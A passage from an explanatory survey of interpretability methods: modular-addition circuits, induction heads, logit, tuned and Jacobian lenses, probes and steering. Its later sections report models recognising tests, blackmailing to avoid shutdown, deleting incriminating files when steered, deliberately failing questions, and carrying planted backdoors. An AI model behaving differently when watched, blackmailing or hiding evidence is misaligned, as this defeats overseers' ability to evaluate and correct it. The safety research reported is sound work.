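Much of the algorithm is visible in the weights. A Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, shows that the embedding matrix contains only six sizable frequencies, five of which matter later in the computation. The matrix from neurons to logits, W_U W_out, consists of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, plus a remainder with under 0.55% of the matrix's norm. For the multiplication between these two matrices, Nanda and colleagues also needed activations. They recorded every neuron on every possible input and found that, for 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using a single frequency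 explained over 85% of the variance.

They then edited the network to check the account. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions of the MLP's activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |

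Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks. The lower losses in the table suggest that what the account leaves out is mostly noise, but they also mean that the account does not match the network exactly. A weighted sum of the five waves explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits.

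Knowing the algorithm helped explain how the network learned it. These networks show grokking, which means they fit the training pairs early but begin to get new pairs right only much later, and quite suddenly. Nanda and colleagues tracked two quantities during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the logits, and excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. For about 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs. From then until about 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was already shifting to the general algorithm before it got better at new pairs. The sudden improvement came after that, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. These measures can't predict when a network will grok, and computing them requires knowing which frequencies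 it will end up using.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the angle-adding algorithm the Clock, because people read a clock by adding angles. To find out whether similar networks always learn it, they trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had normal attention and others had constant attention, which weights all positions equally. Constant attention cannot multiply a by b, and the networks that had it appeared to use a different algorithm.

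These networks average the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

so it lies along a line at half the required angle. Since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, taking absolute values roughly doubles the angle, and ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily. The resulting score for c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm, because the answer depends on which slice of the disc contains the midpoint. Unlike the clock algorithm, it can't distinguish sums on a circle where the two inputs are opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The extra factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is zero for such pairs, so the network has to rely on its other circles.

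The constant-attention network's outputs fit the pizza formula better than the clock formula. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's logits and the clock formula about 75%. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, while the network with normal attention reached 100%. Networks that blended the two types of attention switched from pizza to clock as the share of normal attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms, and many used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did.

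McCracken and colleagues later disputed this contrast, arguing that the clock and the pizza are versions of one scheme, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates and the output combines the sets. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a trained clock model and a trained pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency formed the same flat disc, which is what the pizza algorithm predicts. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. McCracken and colleagues also found that the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b fits first-layer neurons best, without the products that Nanda and colleagues had described.

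The cosine formula still describes the output fairly well. The dispute is about how the network computes that output. It is also partly about how different two computations must be to count as different algorithms, since the outputs of the clock and pizza networks differ measurably. These networks have one layer and fewer than 13,000 possible inputs. It is even less safe to assume that an explanation that fits a language model is the only one.

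### What breaks in a language model

The path expansion fails at the first MLP. With attention weights fixed, attention layers are linear, so an analyst can follow each path separately and add up the results. MLPs are not linear. If two paths contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron with a ReLU, the neuron outputs 1, but treating the paths separately would give 3 + 0 = 3. The analyst can still calculate what each path adds to a neuron's input and how the last layer's neurons affect the logits, but connecting many MLP layers requires knowing what the neurons in between represent. Elhage and colleagues had little success with this. The gap is large because MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Nanda and colleagues could record every neuron on every input to their small model, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token prompts.

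Because of normalisation, the weights alone are not enough to work out what even a single attention head does. The two toy analyses avoided this problem because Nanda and colleagues trained without LayerNorm and Elhage and colleagues left it out of their equations. In a language model, LayerNorm's divisor depends on the prompt and the position, so the analyst must run the model to find it. If two positions have scores of 2 and 1, they get 73% and 27% of the attention. Halving the divisor on the query side doubles both scores, and the split becomes 88% to 12%.

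Many current models use rotary position encoding, in which the rotation changes with the distance between two positions. Instead of a single table of which tokens attend to which, a head in such a model has a separate table for each distance, or 8,000 tables for a prompt of 8,000 tokens.

The number of paths also grows rapidly with model size. Elhage and colleagues found that their two-layer model relied little on information that passed through two heads in succession, so they ignored those paths. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 508,000 such pairs and 163 million chains of three, before counting any MLPs. Heads can also substitute for one another. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which looks for the training examples that produce particular heads, compared changes in the induction behaviour of every head in two models. In Pythia-14M, the heads mostly changed in the same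 direction, while in Pythia-160M, some weakened considerably and others grew stronger.

Finally, nobody has a list of the features in the middle layers of a language model. In a one-layer attention-only model, the vocabulary serves as the list, because every table begins and ends with tokens. In modular addition, the features were sines and cosines, which researchers could infer from the obvious periodicity of the activations. Neither approach works for the middle layers of a language model, so later methods try to learn the list from activations or, in some cases, by decomposing the weights into learned components.

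### Induction heads in larger models

Some of the framework carries over to models of any size, such as separating where a head attends from what it copies. Large models also contain many induction heads, but the evidence for them is different. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and could not derive the mechanism from the weights in models with MLPs. They instead defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's logit.

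Olsson and colleagues also made the larger claim that these heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose sharply from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. (At 0.4 nats, the right token is typically about 1.5 times as probable.) Induction heads formed in the same window, but something else that formed then could have caused the improvement. To test this, they altered the architecture so that each token's key could include the previous token's key, which lets a single layer implement induction. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning.

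Removing induction heads tests their role more directly. In small attention-only models, removal eliminated almost all in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues had no such results for their largest models and called the evidence there correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this experiment on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before but still beat chance. Removing the same number of random heads had little effect. These results show that larger models need induction heads for repeating patterns, a task that suits the heads unusually well, but not that the heads account for most in-context learning in ordinary text.

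The term "induction head" also covers more than the circuit in the two-layer model. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism. In a sequence such as A B ... A, a head in an earlier layer attends from the second A to the first and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after that position. This works only if the residual stream contains positions, which it does not in models with rotary encoding. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the random-token test also matched words across English, French and German. Another, given lines such as "June grape: 1", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. Olsson and colleagues suggested that such heads apply the same matching to more abstract features, but they couldn't verify this from the weights.

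Researchers still identify induction heads by behaviour. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) repeats 50 random tokens and scores each head by how much attention it gives to the token that induction would predict. That score does not measure what the head copies. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that a similar attention-only score was worse than one that also covered the head's output at finding the training examples that promote induction.

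## Reading intermediate layers through the model's vocabulary

A researcher can use a language model's unembedding matrix W_U to translate its middle-layer activations into words, without needing a list of the features in those layers. This works on any model whose activations are accessible, and the simplest versions need no training.

### Which components write the answer

Direct logit attribution splits a logit difference into one term per component, as in the "keep this in mind" example. With the learned scale folded into W_U, the split for the prompt in which John gives a drink to Mary is

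logit difference = Σ_k (u_Mary − u_John) · c_k / s

where u_Mary and u_John are the two names' rows of W_U, c_k is the vector that component k adds at the last position, and s is the number that the final RMSNorm divides by. Suppose that the stream has only two dimensions and that u_Mary − u_John is (3, 0). (The numbers are invented.)

| Component | Vector it adds | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|
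| Embedding of "to" | (1, 0) | 0.75 |
| Early head | (0, 3) | 0 |
| Late head | (4, 1) | 3.00 |
| Last MLP | (−1, 0) | −0.75 |
| Total | (4, 4) | 3.00 |

The root mean square of (4, 4) is 4, so s = 4. The late head's direct contribution accounts for the whole logit difference, and the early head's is 0. But suppose the early head detects that "John" is the repeated name and writes this signal to the second coordinate, and the signal determines which name the late head attends to. Without the early head, the late head attends equally to both names and adds (0, 1). The final state is then (0, 1), and the logit difference falls from 3 to 0.

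Holding s fixed also causes errors. Removing the MLP would change the final state to (5, 4), with a root mean square of 4.53 and a logit difference of 3.31. Subtracting the MLP's contribution of −0.75 with s fixed gives 3.75 instead.

### The logit lens

A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the same translation to the whole stream after layer ℓ:

softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

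Reading an intermediate layer through the model's vocabulary shows what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. The result is a ranked list of tokens for every layer and position.

The logit lens relies on a concept already lying along its output direction. Suppose the output direction for "Mars" is (1, 0), but a middle layer stores the concept along (0, 1) and later layers move it to (1, 0). Leaving normalisation aside, the state (0, 1) gives "Mars" a logit of 0, even though the concept is fully present. In practice, the logit lens works well in late layers and poorly in early ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that it favours certain tokens regardless of the input and fails entirely on some model families, such as BLOOM and OPT.

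### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed learning a correction for each layer:

softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training the tuned lens leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts only the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ, bringing the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens did.

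The tuned lens's training rewards any cue that correlates with the eventual answer, whether or not the model has worked the answer out. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), using a prompt with the answer "red" and the hidden intermediate step "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the layers onward, and "Mars" appeared only further down the list. In the first third of the model, A_ℓ was almost the identity matrix, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens is therefore good for finding how early the output becomes predictable, but it is a poor guide to what the model is computing in the meantime.

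### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues instead measure how a small change to an activation affects what the model goes on to output. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t is a matrix of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final state at position t′ per unit of change in one coordinate at layer ℓ and position t. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages these matrices over prompts, over positions t, and over the present and all later positions t′:

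J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In the "Mars" example, suppose that later layers on average add twice the second coordinate to the first. J_ℓ then has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). It maps the state (0, 1) to (2, 1), which raises the logit of "Mars" from 0 to 2. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity.

The average removes effects that depend on context. If a direction makes "Mars" more likely in one prompt and less likely in another, the two slopes cancel. The average keeps the direction's general tendency to make the model output "Mars", now or later. Including later positions matters because a model often computes a concept well before the word for it is a likely next token.

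Fitting uses 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Each prompt requires one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each coordinate of the final state. For a model of width 4,096, that makes about 4 million backward passes in total, which software runs in batches. In tests on Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on only ten prompts beat the other two lenses. After fitting, each reading requires one extra matrix multiplication.

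The distinction between measuring causes and fitting correlations is less sharp than it sounds. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, point out that if activations h followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian of a function f would equal the slope of the best-fitting linear prediction:

E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

For other distributions the two can differ a lot. Take f(h) = h³, where h is a single number. If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, both slopes are 3. If h is always either 1 or −1, with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3 but the best-fitting line has slope 1. When Yan and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B, the error from non-Gaussian activations and the error from treating the remaining layers as linear were both largest in early layers. (The tuned lens also has a different target, the next-token probabilities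 at the current position.)

### Reading and swapping hidden steps

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" in the middle layers, "seven" in later ones, and the rest of the word in the last few. For the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens showed Claude Opus 4.5's results in the order of the calculation. "21" reached the top of the ranking about 71% of the way through the layers, "42" about eight percentage points later, and "49" only near the end.

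Such readings could be by-products that the model doesn't use. To test this, the researchers exchanged one concept for another inside the activation. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one token, called its J-lens vector. With the vectors for "spider" and "ant" as the columns of V, the swap is

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which recovers the two coordinates, and σ exchanges them. If "spider" has coordinate 5 and "ant" has 1, they become 1 and 5, and everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8 before the swap and 6 after it.

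On 50 questions with one hidden step, swapping the vector for that step produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swaps of the answers did. That is hard to explain if the vector for "spider" simply contains some of the vector for "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. In a poetry example, changing the planned rhyme from "fight" to "light" also changed the word before it, from "coming fight" to "morning light", which counts against that explanation too.

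Swaps worked much less well for some kinds of concept than for others. The researchers made 192 swaps in prompts about countries, months, animals and numbers, such as prompts asking for a country's capital or its language. Only 76 gave the answer that matched the swapped-in concept, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries and none of 48 worked for number words. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected. The model may handle small numbers through some other mechanism, or it may store them along directions that don't match any single token.

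### The J-space and what lies outside it

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of a small number of J-lens vectors, typically at most 25, with no negative weights. The J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of an activation's variance.

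That small part seems to matter a lot for hidden steps. The researchers found a direction for each hidden concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They split each direction into its J-space part, which holds roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the rest, then repeated the swap on 90 prompts.

| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
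| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the independent direction | 61% |
| The rest of the direction | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens that the model was about to output, since removing those would disrupt its answers directly. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

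Plenty of computation therefore happens outside the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at the right width although no character count appeared in the lens. When asked for the count, it put numbers in the J-space, and swapping them changed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which computations will use the J-space, and they warn that a harmful behaviour practised often enough might bypass it.

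Results on long outputs are harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 never tried to blackmail an executive in 180 runs of a scenario where doing so could keep it from being shut down. After the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it tried in 13 of 180 runs, and it said the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. This fits the idea that recognising the test had restrained the model. But removing those vectors also makes the words harder for the model to write, and its later decisions depend on the reasoning it has already written.

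### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts with known hidden steps and checked how often each lens ranked the hidden step near the top. The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small for factual questions and for passages that evoke an unnamed concept, but larger for arithmetic, poetry, misspelled words and prompts in other languages. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on the poetry and unnamed-concept prompts. The order was roughly reversed for predicting the model's next token, with the tuned lens best and the J-lens worst.

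Directions from the two older lenses did have an effect in this comparison, although Barez and colleagues regard those lenses as largely unsuitable for interventions. Removing a J-lens direction changed the output on factual questions about twice as much as removing a direction from the older lenses, and swaps along J-lens directions succeeded substantially more often. The logit lens recovers much of the same content as the J-lens in late layers and needs no fitting, so it is still a reasonable first thing to try.

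The J-lens has done worse in some independent tests. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Refitting on 150 sequences instead of 30 barely helped. The J-lens is expected to predict the final answer poorly, but the post reports that it also did worse than the logit lens on the task where, in theory, it should do better. Gurnee and colleagues had studied only large models and left open whether small ones have a comparable J-space.

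*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports more encouraging results on a larger open model, Qwen3.6-27B. Fitting the lens took about three hours on at most three high-end GPUs. On a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the lens recovered "Italy" from a state 39 layers before the output. At that distance, however, its top token matched the model's output only 2% of the time.

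Wang and Reid also show that averaging Jacobians across prompts can lose information. Over many layers, the Jacobians point in different directions and mostly cancel, leaving only the few directions they share. In Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times, "Italy" was present in both the second and third passes, but the averaged map from one to the other lost it. So a concept's absence from a J-lens reading is weak evidence that the model isn't representing it. Ostrow (2026) shows in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the method favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer, stay roughly constant across token positions and have consistent effects across contexts. A concept that matters only in one unusual context would therefore be easy to miss.

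### Clearer readings from early layers

In roughly the first third of a model, the J-lens returns mostly noise. Either these layers contain no concepts that the model could put into words, or the lens fails to read them. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* provides good evidence that the noise is at least partly due to the lens.

The R-lens changes only the backward pass used in fitting. It treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant and simplifies the slope of the MLP's nonlinear function. It also halves the credit given to each of the two values that a gated MLP multiplies together. If those values are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its ordinary slope gives 6, so the credits add up to 12 when the output is only 6. Halving them brings the total to 6. These changes reduce the errors that build up as the calculation goes back through many layers.

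On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest on the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On nearly all the models, removing R-lens directions for hidden steps reduced accuracy more than removing J-lens or logit-lens directions. Most concepts reappear in later layers, so the R-lens is mainly useful for seeing when a concept arises.

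Another source of noise is that the J-lens gives every position in the fitting text equal weight. Yan and colleagues kept only the 20% of position pairs with the largest Jacobians. On Qwen3-8B, the hidden concept then ranked in the top ten at an average of 22.1 layer-and-position combinations, up from 18.7. Keeping only 1% lowered the average to 16.5. Results on factual questions with a hidden step didn't improve at any setting.

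The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a preliminary result, goes further. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, averages a separate Jacobian J_ℓ,i for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights:

J_ℓ⁺⁺ = Σ_i w_ℓ,i J_ℓ,i

Clusters that give poor readings receive little or negative weight. The method also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out tokens that keep appearing for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so using it takes as little compute as using the original. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds hidden steps more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. But learning the weights requires tasks with known hidden steps, so good scores on similar tasks are less impressive than they would be for a lens fitted on plain text.

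*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) provides a more informative test on a different kind of problem. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B to have backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They then took the directions in which training had changed the weights most and translated them into tokens. The J++ lens ranked a word naming the backdoor higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and placed it among the first ten tokens in 11 of them. The plain J-lens rarely improved the ranking for all layers combined, because it promoted the same unrelated tokens in many layers. Both newer lenses gave mixed results on differences in activations instead of weights. The scores also depend on knowing the backdoor's target word in advance, which a real auditor would not.

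### Concepts longer than one token

All of these lenses can identify only concepts that have their own token. The J-lens shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", so the reader has to guess the rest. It also doesn't show how concepts are related. For example, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show what has eight of what. Some lists also make no sense to anyone.

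Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve the first problem with a template lens covering about 12,700 common words. For each word, they collected passages in which it would naturally come next, averaged the model's activations just before it, and adjusted the average to bring out what distinguishes that word from the others. The J-lens got much worse as the hidden concept grew from one token to four, while the template lens performed about equally well at every length. Using the template lens to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer for the composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping only the first tokens of the names did not. The template lens needs a few hundred forward passes per word, and like the tuned lens it sometimes shows the model's eventual answer instead of an intermediate step. Natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in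 free text, need no fixed vocabulary, but they need more compute and their descriptions can include false claims.

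## Finding one concept with probes and steering vectors

Lenses are poor at showing a concept that has no token of its own, such as "this conversation is a test". A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can instead collect examples with and without it, and find a direction that separates the model's activations on the two sets. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* applied this method to Llama-3.3-70B and found that linear probes could distinguish evaluation prompts from real-use prompts. The probes also classified current safety tests as evaluations, which suggests that the model already represents those tests as artificial.

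### From labelled examples to a direction

The researcher gathers, say, a thousand test prompts and a thousand ordinary ones, runs the model on each, and saves the residual stream h at one layer and one position, often the last token. A linear probe estimates the probability that a prompt is a test as

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. Accuracy on the training examples means very little. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any 4,097 examples perfectly, even with random labels. The researcher therefore sets some examples aside, uses one part of them to choose the layer, and scores the chosen probe once on the rest. Prompts written from the same template should all go into the same part, because otherwise the probe can score well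 by recognising the template.

A common score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher value of w · h than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A difference-of-means direction is simpler, since it needs no training:

v = (average h over test prompts) − (average h over ordinary prompts)

The score for a new prompt is v · h, and the held-out test is the same.

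The two methods can give quite different directions, and the one that detects a concept better can be worse for changing it. Suppose the first coordinate of h holds c + n and the second holds n, where c is 1 for tests and 0 otherwise, and n varies from prompt to prompt independently of c. The difference of means is (1, 0), because n averages out. The best probe is (1, −1), which subtracts n and recovers c exactly. But adding (1, −1) to an activation also lowers n by 1, while adding (1, 0) changes only c.

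### What a high score can mean

A high held-out score shows that a linear readout can recover the label from the activations. Barez and colleagues urge caution in drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone, since the model may never use it.

The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with the concept. If most of the test prompts are multiple-choice questions, a direction for multiple-choice formatting will do well. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* guards against this with a two-by-two dataset that separates a prompt's format from its framing as a test. A difference-of-means direction in Llama-3.1-8B still detected the framing, with an AUROC of about 0.81, but it does not predict which questions the model will deliberately get wrong.

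Several controls help narrow down what a probe has found. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced one for tasks that label individual words, such as tagging parts of speech. They assign each distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, then train the same kind of probe on these tags. A probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. If one probe scores 97% on the real task and 80% on the random one, and another scores 95% and 50% (invented numbers), the second is better evidence about the model despite its lower accuracy on the real task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the kind of error this control catches, in which a probe maps "walk" to "verb" whatever its role in the sentence.

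*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task doesn't resemble language, because it removes all ambiguity and the best possible model for it only memorises. For labels that apply to whole prompts, a simpler check is to shuffle the labels. Held-out accuracy should then drop to chance, and if it doesn't, something has leaked between the training and test sets.

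Another easy control is a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared such classifiers with probes for harmful requests. The probes did clearly better on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that only sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also failed on another. This problem can be invisible in AUROC, because adding 2 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged but pushes many harmless prompts over a fixed threshold.

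Testing a probe on data unlike its training data can also show that its label covers more than one thing. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 deception probes. The best single probe improved on the baseline AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. The design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or training data. These results are a reason not to call any one of these directions the model's representation of deception.

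None of these controls tests whether the model uses the direction. For that, one can remove it:

h′ = h − (v̂ · h) v̂

where v̂ is v scaled to length one. If the behaviour changes, and removing random directions doesn't change it, the model probably depends on something along v. A null result is harder to read. The same information may lie along other directions too, or later layers may write it back, as happened with some hidden concepts in the J-space experiments. It is worth training a new probe after the removal to see whether the concept is still there.

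### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of the vector during the run:

h′ = h + αv

With an unscaled difference of means, α = 1 moves the average activation for ordinary prompts exactly onto the average for test prompts. A negative α moves activations in the opposite direction. The researcher must choose a layer, a strength and the token positions to edit. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) searches over layers and then over strengths to balance the intended effect with coherent text. This search should use different prompts from the final evaluation, because otherwise the reported effect is partly the result of picking the best of many settings.

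A steering vector's average effect can hide large differences between prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments by Tan and colleagues in which a vector's effect was strong on some prompts, absent on others and reversed on the rest. The vectors often worked poorly when the prompts were slightly reworded.

Damage to other abilities varies even more. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) made models express a given concept while answering unrelated questions. In a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a small set of school maths problems fell from 97% to 93% with prompting, and to 7% with one type of trained steering vector. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for making Llama-3.3-70B more honest lowered its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 16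 points. The same method largely preserved abilities when it steered towards compassion, but the honesty version corrected neutral text that didn't need it.

Steering can also do damage that capability tests don't detect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering barely changed scores on MMLU and a trivia test, but attempts to trick the models into harmful answers succeeded more often.

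### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the best-known use of steering. Its alignment tests included 100 honeypots, invented scenarios in which the model could benefit from doing something unethical. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in them, but in over 80% of cases it remarked that the scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

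The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent the model's recognition that it is being tested. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for two short texts, such as one stating that the AI is being tested and one stating that it is talking with a user. The researchers subtracted one direction at a time at every token position. Subtracting any of the 14 made the model remark less often on being tested. Subtracting some of them also led the model to take misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios.

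| Test set | Said it was a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

In one honeypot, the model had a chance to delete files that incriminated it. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. With one of the testing directions subtracted, it deleted them. This suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when it doesn't mention the test. However, the steered model didn't reason about the deletion first, as its predecessors usually did before misbehaving, so the vector may simply have impaired its thinking.

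Ten random SAE features of the same size produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the result isn't due to an arbitrary disturbance. The evidence is weaker for the four text-pair vectors, because the researchers scaled them separately. They also tuned the steering strengths by hand.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains its move away from full reverse engineering, overstates the result when it says that misalignment of 0% turned out to be roughly 8%. The 8% comes from the most effective directions, on one of several test sets, in a model with altered activations, so it does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. The paper also says the model deliberately chose the ethical action in order to pass, but Anthropic's researchers say they don't understand the mechanism, and that recognising a test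 might simply remind the model of its principles. They also tested the features without steering, on 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, and found that they distinguished aligned from misaligned responses better than chance, but only weakly.

The audit does establish that the 0% score depended partly on something along these directions. That made the score less reassuring, and reading the outputs alone would not have provided the same evidence.

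A replication by a team at the UK AI Security Institute raises a more serious doubt about the controls. The team repeated the method on GLM-5, an open model, in a scenario that gives the model an incentive to commit blackmail. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that a vector made from two sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for recognising tests. The team still thought that Anthropic's experiments probably revealed a real effect. But Anthropic's controls for Sonnet 4.5 did not include vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences. Future audits should include them.

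Other experiments make the general idea more plausible but don't settle this case. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to write Python type hints during evaluation but not in deployment, so its deployed behaviour was known in advance. During evaluation, a steering vector made the model act as if it were deployed. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the task. In *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, a vector from 270 pairs of prompts pushed a model towards expecting an automated grader instead of a human one. The model behaved worse in two scenarios and slightly better in a third. So there may be no single "test" direction whose removal shows how a model would otherwise behave. In June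 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal states of the newer Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Predicting which features will steer

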